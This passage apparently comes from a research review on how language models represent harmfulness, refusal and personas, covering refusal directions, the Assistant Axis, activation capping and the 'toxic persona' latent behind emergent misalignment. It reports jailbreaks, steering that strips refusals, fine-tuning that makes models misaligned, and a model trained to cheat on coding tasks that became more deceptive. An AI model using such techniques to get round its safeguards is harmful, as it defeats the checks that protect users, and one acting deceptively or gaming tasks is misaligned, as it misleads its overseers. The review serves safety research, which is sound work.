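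The separation between harmfulness and refusal also changes how to read earlier evidence about jailbreaks. Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix, a string of apparently meaningless text added to a request, suppressed the refusal direction in one small model. The activations then resembled those for harmless requests. But they measured this at the last token of the prompt, where the resemblance may show only that the model was about to comply. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness score often stayed high under adversarial suffixes and elaborate prompt templates. Persuasive rewording sometimes reversed the score, so in those cases the model may have failed to recognise the harm.

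Harmfulness is also represented by more than one direction. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories of harm, while the corresponding refusal directions averaged 0.89. The researchers then subtracted different harmfulness directions from requests in the hate category and asked the model whether each request could cause harm. Subtracting a direction from the same category or from adult content made the model answer "No" every time. Subtracting one from political campaigning did so 32 per cent of the time, and the average across all categories was 52 per cent.

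These differences limit how well a single harmfulness score can detect harm. A classifier based on the score in Qwen2 caught only 21.5 per cent of the sexual content in an unfamiliar moderation dataset. After the researchers added about 50 examples of such content to the harmful average, it caught 94.1 per cent. The format may explain part of the initial failure, because many texts in that dataset were not clear requests.

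### Several refusal directions

Models also decline requests that are not harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed refusal directions for 11 kinds of request and tested them in three chat models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma, the directions fell into two clusters. One covered safety and content policy: general safety requests from two datasets, hate speech, help with crime, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The other covered requests that treat the model as human, tasks it cannot perform, incomplete requests, and questions without a definite answer.

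Cosines between the 11 directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but ranged from 0.92 between hate speech and crime to −0.06 between incomplete requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. Sampling error does not explain the differences between directions, because directions computed from different samples of the same kind of request had cosines of about 0.98. Subject matter probably does not fully explain them either, since each kind of request covered many subjects.

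Despite these differences, adding any of the directions at high strength made Gemma refuse almost everything. At lower strengths the two clusters behaved differently, as these ranges for the share of requests refused show:

| Steering strength | Safety cluster: harmful requests | Safety cluster: harmless requests | Other cluster: harmful requests | Other cluster: harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
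| Low | 95–99% | 56–82% | 91–96% | 38–40% |
| Moderate | 99–100% | 96–100% | 94–100% | 47–71% |
| High | 100% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 88–97% |

At moderate strength, the safety directions made the model refuse nearly every harmless request, while the others did not. The directions are therefore behaviourally equivalent only near saturation, where refusal rates can hardly rise further. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because the paper's tables give slightly different values for the same directions at high strength.

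The choice of direction also changed the reasons the models gave for refusing. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as human, all its refusals of harmful requests cited its limitations as an AI. When they used the direction for incomplete requests, 76 per cent of its refusals cited an unclear request. The contrast was weaker in Llama, where steering along the first direction most often produced a safety refusal.

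The researchers tested whether the directions tracked the subject of a prompt rather than the reason for refusing it. They rewrote the prompts used to build a direction, keeping the subject but inviting a different kind of refusal. When they rebuilt a safety direction from prompts rewritten as capability requests, the number of refusals that cited capability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six rewritings had no such effect, so the directions seem to only partly encode the reason for refusing.

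Joad and colleagues attribute the similar steering effects to a shared core of SAE latents, with additional latents for particular reasons and subjects. Steering with small sets of refusal latents raised refusals, while random sets had much weaker effects. For each of 11 kinds of request, they also ranked the latents at three layers by how much more often each latent fired for refused requests than for accepted ones. At each layer, between 878 and 893 of the top 1,000 latents appeared in all 11 lists. That overlap may be inflated, because only a small fraction of latents fire at any one token, and such long lists may include many that do not distinguish refused requests from accepted ones. The steering result is better evidence for a shared component.

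### How one direction and many can fit the same data

These findings can be compatible. Suppose that a model's activation consists of two numbers, and that the model refuses when the first exceeds 4. It cites danger as its reason if the second is positive, and its own limitations if the second is negative. The directions a = (0.8, 0.6) and b = (0.6, −0.8) are perpendicular, but both increase the first number, so adding enough of either makes the model refuse.

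Steering by 10 from (0, 0) gives (8, 6) along a and (6, −8) along b. The model refuses in both cases but gives different reasons. Steering by 6 gives (4.8, 3.6) along a and (3.6, −4.8) along b, and the model refuses only along a. "One direction" refers to the first coordinate, which determines whether the model refuses, and "many directions" refers to the vectors that have a component along it.

Projecting out each direction can reveal a difference between them even when strong steering cannot. If a harmful request has the activation (10, 0), projecting out a leaves (3.6, −4.8) and the model no longer refuses, whereas projecting out b leaves (6.4, 4.8) and the model still refuses. So b can induce refusals even though the model can refuse without it.

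The projection results from Joad and colleagues partly fit this picture. In Gemma, projecting out one direction derived from safety refusals left 0 to 15 per cent of refusals in the safety cluster, but 34 to 45 per cent in the other cluster. But in a separate test on a mixed set of requests, none of the 11 directions removed more than 14 per cent of refusals, even though adding any of them could induce refusals. The prompts used to compute a direction evidently matter a great deal. The paper also reports that a direction computed from all 11 kinds of request removed 81 per cent of refusals, but its detailed results show an average of about 45 per cent for such directions.

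### Concept cones

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations. They looked for directions that induced refusals when added and prevented them when projected out, with little effect on answers to harmless requests. They then extended the search to whole regions of activation space, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of every non-zero combination

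r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with each λᵢ ≥ 0,

where the b vectors are perpendicular and have length one. The coefficients cannot be negative because reversing a refusal direction would discourage refusal.

In the two-number example, every such combination of a and b increases the first number, so adding any of them promotes refusal. Many steering directions can therefore exist even if there is only one underlying coordinate. The projection requirement is harder to satisfy, because if five perpendicular directions had equal shares of that coordinate, projecting out one of them would remove only a fifth of it. A cone in which removing any single direction prevents refusals is therefore better evidence of a more complex mechanism, though a model's non-linear layers could complicate this reasoning.

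The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, testing 256 directions sampled from each cone. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones. In a small Gemma model, projecting out several representationally independent directions removed more refusals with each direction added, although each addition helped less than the last. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce this gain. The independent directions therefore seem to contribute to refusal in partly different ways.

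An optimiser can also find directions that a model rarely uses. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by optimising suffixes that suppressed one of the independent directions. This shows that text can affect that direction, but the suffixes are unlike ordinary prompts. The researchers also trained all their directions towards the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

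### What "the safety representation" can mean

Researchers making a claim about "the safety representation" need to specify whether they mean harm recognition, refusal or the reason given for refusing, because the choice can reverse the conclusion. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests, it began to accept new ones, but its harmfulness scores for them barely changed. Someone who measured only refusals would conclude that the training had removed the model's safety, even though its harm recognition was almost intact.

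The same ambiguity affects comparisons with factuality and persona. A model may refuse a harmless request because it lacks the knowledge to answer. A persona that reduces refusals could weaken the model's recognition of harm, or only the effect of that recognition on the reply. The cosine that Zhong and Li found between a compliant persona and the refusal direction does not distinguish these two possibilities, because it does not measure how the persona relates to harmfulness.

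## Persona: traits, characters and the default assistant

The word "persona" covers at least three things a model might represent. A trait is a single disposition, such as sycophancy. A character, such as a pirate or a tutor, combines many traits with an identity and a way of speaking. The default assistant is the character a chat model presents unless asked for another. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) points out that the field has no precise definition of "persona" and uses the word interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character".

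Researchers have found a direction or vector for each, using different comparisons:

| Notion | Example | Representation | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | Sycophancy | Persona vector | Mean activation when the model shows the trait, minus the mean when it suppresses it |
| Character | Pirate | Role vector | Mean activation when the model plays the character |
| Default assistant | Replies with no assigned role | Assistant Axis | Mean activation as the default assistant, minus the mean of the role vectors |

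Researchers have also looked for personas among SAE latents.

### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they started with three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's first step. For each trait, the researchers write five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair to induce the trait and one to suppress it. The model answers 20 questions under each prompt, which gives 200 responses per trait.

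A second language model then scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only responses that pass a threshold on both. Without this filter, the "evil" average would include responses in which the model refused to play an evil character. The researchers then average the residual stream over all the tokens of each remaining response and take the difference in means between the two groups.

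Comparisons between persona vectors and the refusal direction depend on where each is measured. Researchers read the refusal direction before the reply begins, but they average a persona vector over the reply itself, including its vocabulary and tone. The contrasting prompt also affects what a persona vector measures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used a prompt that just asked the model to be helpful instead of one that suppressed the trait, so its vectors measure distance from ordinary behaviour rather than from the trait's opposite.

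Researchers monitor a trait by measuring the component of new activations along its vector, and change the trait by steering activations along that vector. Chen and colleagues used these vectors to predict and control the personality changes that fine-tuning produces. They also proposed preventative steering, which applies a vector during training.

Hallucination fits oddly in the original list because inventing facts is also a failure of factuality. The prompts induce fabrication, so the vector probably reflects a willingness to make things up more than the lack of a particular fact. Its effects still differ from those of other traits. When Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B along six persona vectors, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5 per cent for every trait except hallucination. In Qwen, the best layer for steering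 was 16 for hallucination and 20 for the other traits. Persona vectors are therefore a poor basis for assuming that persona and factuality are separate.

The hallucination vector is also hard to evaluate because hallucinations lower the usual coherence score. Steering that successfully produces them will therefore seem to make the model less coherent.

### When trait vectors form, and how they interact

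Persona vectors appear early in training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted them from 17 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretrained models do not reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex in the third person and had the model continue the description. The method yielded working vectors after 0.22 per cent of pretraining. The traits may emerge even earlier, because the method requires a model that can already write coherent text.

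The early vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with their final versions, but they still steered the finished chat model. A direction computed from text about Alex therefore changed how the assistant replied, which suggests that the model uses at least part of the same representation for its own traits and for those of people it describes. Later training mostly changed how strongly the traits responded to steering. Evil and sycophancy became harder to induce when the developers trained the model on preferences between pairs of answers. The traits developed at different rates. Evil was close to its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

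Trait vectors overlap, so steering towards one trait can also affect another. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a correlation of 0.60, and steering towards nervousness also affected carelessness, though less strongly. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested pairs of traits and found that they interfered destructively only when the model showed neither by default and both depended on steering. Traits that the model already expressed were more stable in combination.

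Detecting a trait does not guarantee control over it. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found directions for the Big Five, a standard set of human personality dimensions, but their steering effects depended heavily on context, and explicit personality instructions in the prompt overrode them. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far a vector separated examples and how well it steered.

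Fine-tuning provides further evidence that persona traits do not all share a single mechanism. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, then measured the same behaviour on other subjects. When they converted each rate to the corresponding point on a normal distribution, the rates for two subjects usually fell along a straight line. For unsafe advice, the line from medical to do-it-yourself questions had a slope of 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three, so the behaviour spread less when they trained the later layers. Sycophancy spread almost completely to other subjects whichever layers they trained.

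### The Assistant Axis

A chat model's default character combines too many traits to build from persona vectors one at a time. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead compared it with 275 other roles, including editors, jesters and ghosts, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, they generated 1,200 responses by combining five system prompts with 240 questions. A judge model separated responses that fully adopted the role from those that showed some of its qualities but still identified as an AI. They then averaged the activations over the response tokens to get a role vector. Many roles yielded two vectors, one for each level of role-play, so each model had between 377 and 463.

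The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles. The first component ran from bards, ghosts and tricksters to evaluators, analysts and consultants. Roles had similar positions along it across the models, with correlations above 0.92. Later components were harder to interpret and differed more between models.

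The default assistant was almost at one end of the first component. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles, it was 0.03 from the nearer end, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the next nine components. The experimental design may explain some of this pattern, because the data include both complete and partial versions of many roles and so vary in how much the model still sounds like an AI assistant.

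For later experiments, Lu and colleagues defined the axis directly as the mean activation for the default assistant minus the mean activation for all fully adopted roles. This direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component at each model's middle layer. It captures only one aspect of character, and all the persona components together accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations during ordinary chat.

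Steering along the axis changed which character the model adopted. The researchers asked models to play professional roles, such as economist or debugger. Models normally still described themselves as AI in these roles, but pushing activations away from the assistant made them more likely to stop doing so. Qwen invented human biographies, including a birthplace in São Paulo, while Gemma more often adopted non-human identities. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, theatrical prose.

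The axis also affects what pretrained models write. When Lu and colleagues added each chat model's axis to its pretrained counterpart and prompted the pretrained model with "My job is to", the continuations from both Gemma and Llama described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Chat training therefore seems to build the assistant partly from helpful human characters that the model already represents. The experiment does not show that pretrained models contain a complete assistant, because the axis came from chat-trained models.

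### Drift during conversation

To see whether the default character persists, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects and tracked the average position of the replies along the Assistant Axis. The models stayed in the assistant's normal range when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern held for all three models and all three simulated users, but real users may behave differently.

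Where a reply fell along the axis depended more on the user's latest message than on the position of the previous reply, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual loss of character. A regression on the meaning of the user's message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in the next reply's position, but only about 10 per cent of the variance in how far it moved from the previous reply. In one conversation, Qwen began as an information broker who helped with insider trading, then returned to the assistant's range after several requests for ordinary explanations. The character seems to depend largely on the user's current request, although earlier turns influence what the user asks next.

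The result for coding may not hold for much longer tasks. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models as coding agents in long sessions and found that some changed substantially in manner and in how they described themselves. Shortening the accumulated context did not reliably reverse these changes. The study measured behaviour, not position along the Assistant Axis, so the models may have changed in ways the axis does not capture.

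Distance from the assistant predicts harm only moderately well. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second, combining 2,750 openings with 440 requests. The position after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful replies at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for 15 to 27 per cent of the variance. Angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but Qwen complied more often as a demon. Replies near the assistant end were rarely harmful, so leaving that region appears to make harmful behaviour possible without determining whether it occurs.

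### Capping activations

Lu and colleagues used the axis to keep models near their default character. Constant steering towards the assistant could impair their abilities, so the researchers intervened only when the component along the axis fell below a threshold τ. If v is the axis scaled to length one, the new activation is

h_new = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

For example, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 3, the activation (2, 1) has a component of 2 along v. The intervention changes it to (2.6, 1.8), whose component is 3, and leaves any activation with a component above 3 unchanged. Although the method is called activation capping, this version sets a minimum. Unlike projection, it preserves differences between activations already in the normal range.

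Intervening worked best at 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama, all in the second half of the network. The threshold was the 25th percentile of positions in a large set of assistant and role-play responses, close to the default assistant's average.

The researchers tested the method on 1,100 jailbreaks that asked models to adopt a character willing to help with harmful requests. Without capping, the three models gave harmful replies to 65 to 89 per cent of these prompts, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when they received the harmful question alone. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent, according to the paper. Anthropic, which took part in the research, gives the reduction as "roughly 50%" in its own summary. Even the larger reduction would leave about a quarter to a third of the replies harmful.

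Capping did not reduce overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved it. These results may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the same jailbreaks and ability tests to choose the best setting. They then replayed several longer conversations with capping. In one, Llama's original response endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped response acknowledged the distress and suggested that the user seek support from other people.

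### Playing a character and writing about one

When a model plays a character, the character might replace the assistant or be a part that the assistant performs. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE to compare these possibilities in Gemma-3-4B. Its 42,500 examples covered the default assistant, stories about characters, and four roles that the model played itself: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog.

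They looked for latents that were active at the boundary between turns or at the words "you" and "I". After several filters, they counted how many latents were prominently active in more than one setting:

| Layer | Assistant and role-play | Assistant and story |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30 | 1 |
| 17 | 44 | 7 |
| 22 | 24 | 4 |

Played characters therefore shared much more with the assistant than characters in stories did. The table probably understates what all three have in common, because one filter removed latents that were similarly active in every setting, but the difference between the columns is still large.

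Steering individual latents also separated a character's identity from its traits. Some latents made the assistant interrupt the role and comment on how it would play the character. Others kept the character's identity but gave it the assistant's habits, such as repeatedly offering help. These latents are direct evidence that a model can change a trait without changing the character, but they are rare. The researchers found only eight assistant-inducing latents at layer 9, five at layer 17 and two at layer 22.

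Danilov and colleagues also found latents for an immersed style of generation that distinguished role-play and stories from the assistant. These latents sometimes activated in ordinary conversations when the user expressed strong emotion, and the assistant's replies became theatrical. Gemma entered this state immediately, while Llama moved into it over several turns. The results fit the drift that Lu and colleagues observed in emotional conversations, although they used different methods and mostly different models.

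### The "toxic persona" latent

Persona research also offers an explanation for emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code or on incorrect advice about topics like health, law and car maintenance. They then used an SAE with 2.1 million latents to find what had changed inside the model.

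Researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10 per cent of answers incoherent. Subtracting these latents' directions from the fine-tuned models' activations reduced misalignment.

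The strongest of the ten was latent 10, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" latent. The texts that activated it most were mainly toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It also responded strongly to jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona, and steering GPT-4o along it produced answers like those of a comically evil character.

The researchers selected latents by their effect on misalignment, so latent 10's effect is not independent evidence for this interpretation. The texts provide better support, as do the written reasoning steps of o3-mini, another OpenAI model. When the researchers rewarded o3-mini for bad answers, its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" or another alternative persona. The increase in latent 10 also perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models across the fine-tuning datasets.

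Latent 10 became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although the evaluation found no misaligned answers at that level. Models trained on higher proportions of bad data did become misaligned, so the latent may give an early warning. It also became more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which scored zero for misalignment on the main evaluation but had become more deceptive. The latent may therefore respond to a broader range of misconduct than its name implies.

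Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters during pretraining, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen a malicious character, because strengthening it makes the model more likely to produce that advice. The character's other habits would become stronger too, which would explain why misconduct spreads to unrelated subjects.

### Replication in four open models

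In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in four open-weight models. They fine-tuned one version of each model on subtly harmful advice and another on sound advice about the same subject. Comparing the two versions removed changes due only to the subject. Training on the harmful advice strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened latents for refusal, safety and the assistant's identity.

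The researchers selected 25 to 39 promising latents in each model and steered the version trained on sound advice. About one in five caused misalignment. The table gives the strongest result for each model, with no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent, alongside the rates that harmful fine-tuning produced across three subjects:

| Model | Best single latent | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
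| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 25–35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35% | 17–28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 23–27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16% | 21–27% |

The 62 per cent figure is an outlier and the best result from 29 latents and several steering strengths, measured on eight questions with 30 answers each. The latent behind it responds to attempts to turn an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" one. When steered, Gemma 3 sometimes added disclaimers that its suggestions were hypothetical.

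A comparison with random latents supports a causal role for the selected ones. Both groups came from the 200 latents that fine-tuning had strengthened most, so the random latents are a stricter control than a random direction would be. In Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, the best misalignment rates averaged 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the selected latents and 0.06 to 0.2 per cent for the random ones.

The latent that caused the most misalignment was not always the most effective at removing it. Subtracting the strongest latents did not restore Qwen and Gemma 2 across all subjects, while another Gemma 2 latent reduced misalignment to about 1 per cent. In medically trained Llama, adding back a latent for claims about the assistant's role reduced misalignment from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent, so restoring the assistant persona may work as well as suppressing a malicious one. A malicious character can therefore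 be enough to produce misalignment without being the only representation that maintains it.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for texts that activated the harmful latents. They found texts about villains, accounts of domination, and diverse texts that shared a mocking tone. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not cleanly cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers based on them raised it to as much as 10.4 per cent in Gemma 3. Such examples may attach an existing character to the assistant's role, as the title *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* suggests. However, the examples differed from the documents in both format and wording, so the experiment does not show which was responsible.

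### Where in the model a persona arises

The layers that best distinguish personas may again differ from those where steering changes behaviour. Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, gave three models statements expressing 14 personality traits, ethical theories and political views. The activations for different personas diverged widely only in the final third of the layers. In Llama 3's last layer, different ethical views overlapped on 17.6 per cent of the activation's entries, while political views were more distinct. But the models were only reading statements of these views, and the researchers did not alter the activations to test their effect on behaviour. When Mukherjee and colleagues steered a Qwen model towards unsafe advice, steering at the middle layers had the strongest effect.

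Izawa and colleagues narrowed the search to individual attention heads. They computed persona vectors at the input and output of every attention and feed-forward block and found that the direction changed sharply at one attention block (layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B), then stayed stable. They then scored each head in that block by the dot product between its contribution to the persona vector and the whole block's contribution. Three heads in each model scored highly for all six personas, which ranged from evil to humorous. The researchers call them style modulation heads.

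Steering only these heads usually balanced trait expression and coherence better than steering the residual stream. It was the best option in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. To test whether trait expression depended on such heads, the researchers gave Qwen prompts that induced each trait and set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero. Trait scores fell sharply, while coherence and general knowledge stayed stable. Zeroing random heads caused no comparable drop.

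This is good evidence that a model can fail to adopt a prompted persona while keeping its factual knowledge. But the ablation removed heads from layers 20, 15 and 19 in turn, so it does not show that the whole effect depends on three heads. The heads may also carry persona instructions from the system prompt to the reply. If so, they would not necessarily maintain the default assistant or a character learned through fine-tuning. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B, which are larger and have different architectures, had such heads in several layers.

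### Do these directions represent character or style?

Since researchers average persona vectors over replies, the vectors could reflect tone and vocabulary more than character. Several findings support this. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared persona vectors with features from a method related to SAEs, and a feature for elaborate, dramatic prose was among the ten closest matches for both the evil and hallucination vectors. Steering a model extremely far from the assistant persona produces theatrical prose, and many of the misalignment latents in GPT-4o concern sarcasm. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that formal tone and bullet points were among the easiest properties to steer, but rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest.

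Style alone does not explain the results for the default assistant. Danilov and colleagues reworded the prompts that assigned roles and discarded boundary latents that did not remain active, which made the latents less likely to be responding to particular phrases. They also distinguished latents that changed tone from those that introduced a subject, such as machinery or teaching. Stories and role-play both contained vivid prose, but only role-play retained much of the model's representation of the assistant. Steering along the Assistant Axis also changed the substance of replies. When a prompt told Llama to play an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment, the unsteered model suggested vandalism and cyberattacks, while the steered model suggested boycotts and reports to regulators.

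The evidence on misalignment also partly controls for style. Wang and colleagues counted satirical or absurd answers as incoherent, so a joking style alone could not raise the misalignment score. They also found that subtly incorrect advice, written with plausible technical detail, caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly bad advice. A model can therefore learn a harmful character from examples that do not sound malicious. In the attention-head experiments, steering Llama towards harmful traits worked less well through the style modulation heads than through the residual stream after attention, which suggests that harmful replies require more than a change of style.

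Even so, it may be impossible to separate style from content completely. In GPT-4o, steering along the latent for sarcasm and satire, which looks stylistic, increased factual errors, perhaps because sarcastic speakers often say things they do not mean. Steering along the toxic persona latent increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors.

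## Do factuality and safety share a mechanism?

Factuality requires a model to decline to answer when it does not know the answer, and safety requires it to decline when the answer would help someone do harm. Two studies have looked for a link between these behaviours inside the model, and their results seem to conflict. In one, steering a model towards true answers made it comply with most harmful requests. In the other, refusals from ignorance and refusals on safety grounds corresponded to similar directions in the model's activations.

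### Steering towards truth

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. To find a direction for hallucination, they trained the model to answer TruthfulQA questions incorrectly. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that learns a small correction to the model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Their correction had a rank of 1, so it could only add multiples of a single vector to a layer's output. They used that vector as the hallucination direction, and subtracting it steered the model towards truthful answers.

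They then measured the model's accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions and tested it on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and StrongREJECT. An attack counted as successful if the classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled the reply unsafe.

| Strength of steering towards truth | TruthfulQA accuracy | Successful attacks (AdvBench) | Successful attacks (StrongREJECT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (towards hallucination) | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
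| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At the highest strength, accuracy had nearly doubled and three quarters of the AdvBench requests succeeded. Going from strength 3 to 4 added only 2.8 points of accuracy but 40.8 points of successful attacks on AdvBench. At strength 2 the model had lost hardly any refusals, but it had gained only 1.2 points of accuracy, so no setting made it much more truthful without losing many refusals. The sudden jump in successful attacks would be expected if refusing is close to a yes-or-no decision that changes once the intervention is strong enough. The jump is not enough to tell whether the intervention acts on the refusal signal itself or on something that refusal depends on.

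Two existing methods for making models more truthful, inference-time intervention and TruthX, had the same side effect in Llama-3-8B. Inference-time intervention shifts the outputs of selected attention heads, while TruthX learns a truthful direction with an autoencoder. Mahmoud and colleagues also applied inference-time intervention to three Llama-2 chat models. AdvBench attacks against the steered models succeeded 26 per cent of the time at 7 billion parameters, 9 per cent at 13 billion and 21 per cent at 70 billion. The researchers give no unsteered rates alongside these figures, so it is unclear how much of the vulnerability came from steering.

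The attack rates also count some harmless replies. In one published example of a successful attack, the request is for a tutorial on starting a fire that spreads "quickly and safely", and the steered model gives an ordinary guide to lighting a campfire. The rates therefore measure lost refusals better than they measure harmful help.

### Attention heads that affect both

Mahmoud and colleagues explain the trade-off by an overlap between the attention heads that support hallucination and those that support refusal. To find the first group, they gave the model TruthfulQA questions with one right and one wrong option, set each head's output to zero in turn, and scored the head as follows:

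C = (fall in log-probability of the wrong answer) − (fall in log-probability of the right answer)

If removing a head lowers the log-probability of the wrong answer by 0.5 and that of the right answer by 0.1, the head scores 0.4, which marks it as supporting the error. For refusal, the score compared a refusal with a harmful reply. The researchers call the overlap between the two groups of heads notable. When they patched out the top 20 overlapping heads and increased the relative contribution of heads that do not support refusal, attacks succeeded much more often.

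The choice of prompts may have exaggerated this overlap. The researchers located refusal heads using 157 StrongREJECT prompts on which steering towards truth had already stopped the model from refusing, which favours heads that the steering affects. Both tests also made the model answer A or B, so a head that carries the chosen letter to the output could score highly in both, even if it had nothing to do with truth or harm. Some overlap would also occur by chance, since two random lists of 100 from Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads would share about ten.

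Even a real overlap between heads would not establish a shared representation. Each head in this model outputs a vector of 128 numbers, which could carry signals about truth and refusal along different directions. Mahmoud and colleagues accept that heads can carry several signals, and their remedy relies on it. The patching experiment shows that the chosen heads matter for refusal. To show that the same heads matter for truthfulness, the researchers would have needed to measure TruthfulQA accuracy with those heads patched out, and compare both the refusal and accuracy results with those for random heads.

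### Shared representation or general damage?

Strong steering may have damaged the model in general, and refusal may have been among the first things to fail. Mahmoud and colleagues report neither a control with random directions nor a fluency check for the steering experiment. Some of their examples suggest that steering disrupted the start of the reply. One steered reply opens with "I'm't excited to talk about a virus" and another with "I'm'd be happy to help you", as if the model had started to refuse and then switched, though both continue in fluent English.

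The rise in accuracy is the best argument against general damage, since a damaged model should get more questions wrong. But this argument is weaker on TruthfulQA than on most tests, because its questions are designed to elicit popular falsehoods. The unsteered model scored only 14.4 per cent. If the test offered four options per question, guessing would score 25 per cent, about the same as the most strongly steered model. Disrupting a model's preference for popular falsehoods could therefore look like an improvement in truthfulness.

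Steering a model for purposes unrelated to safety can also weaken its safety. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that steering models to write in JSON, a data format, made them refuse harmful requests less often. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* found that steering mostly preserved refusals of plain harmful requests but made models easier to jailbreak.

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) ran the reverse experiment in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, strengthening refusal and measuring factuality. They looked at which SAE latents were active when Phi-3 Mini refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, picked the one that most reliably increased refusals, and held it at a high value. On a set of harmful prompts called Wild Guard, refusals rose from 58 to 96 per cent at the higher of their two main settings. Accuracy fell from 69 to 36 per cent on the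 general-knowledge test MMLU, from 65 to 54 per cent on TruthfulQA, and from 83 to 36 per cent on school mathematics.

Refusals did not directly cause these losses, since O'Brien and colleagues found none in the steered model's test answers. On MMLU, the model instead strongly favored option C. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar, with smaller losses when the steering was weaker. These losses are weak evidence that refusal and factual recall share a representation, because accuracy could fall even further when the researchers amplified a latent that made the model talk about Western philosophy. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The researchers concluded that the losses reflect a limitation of steering with latents, not a specific conflict between safety and ability.

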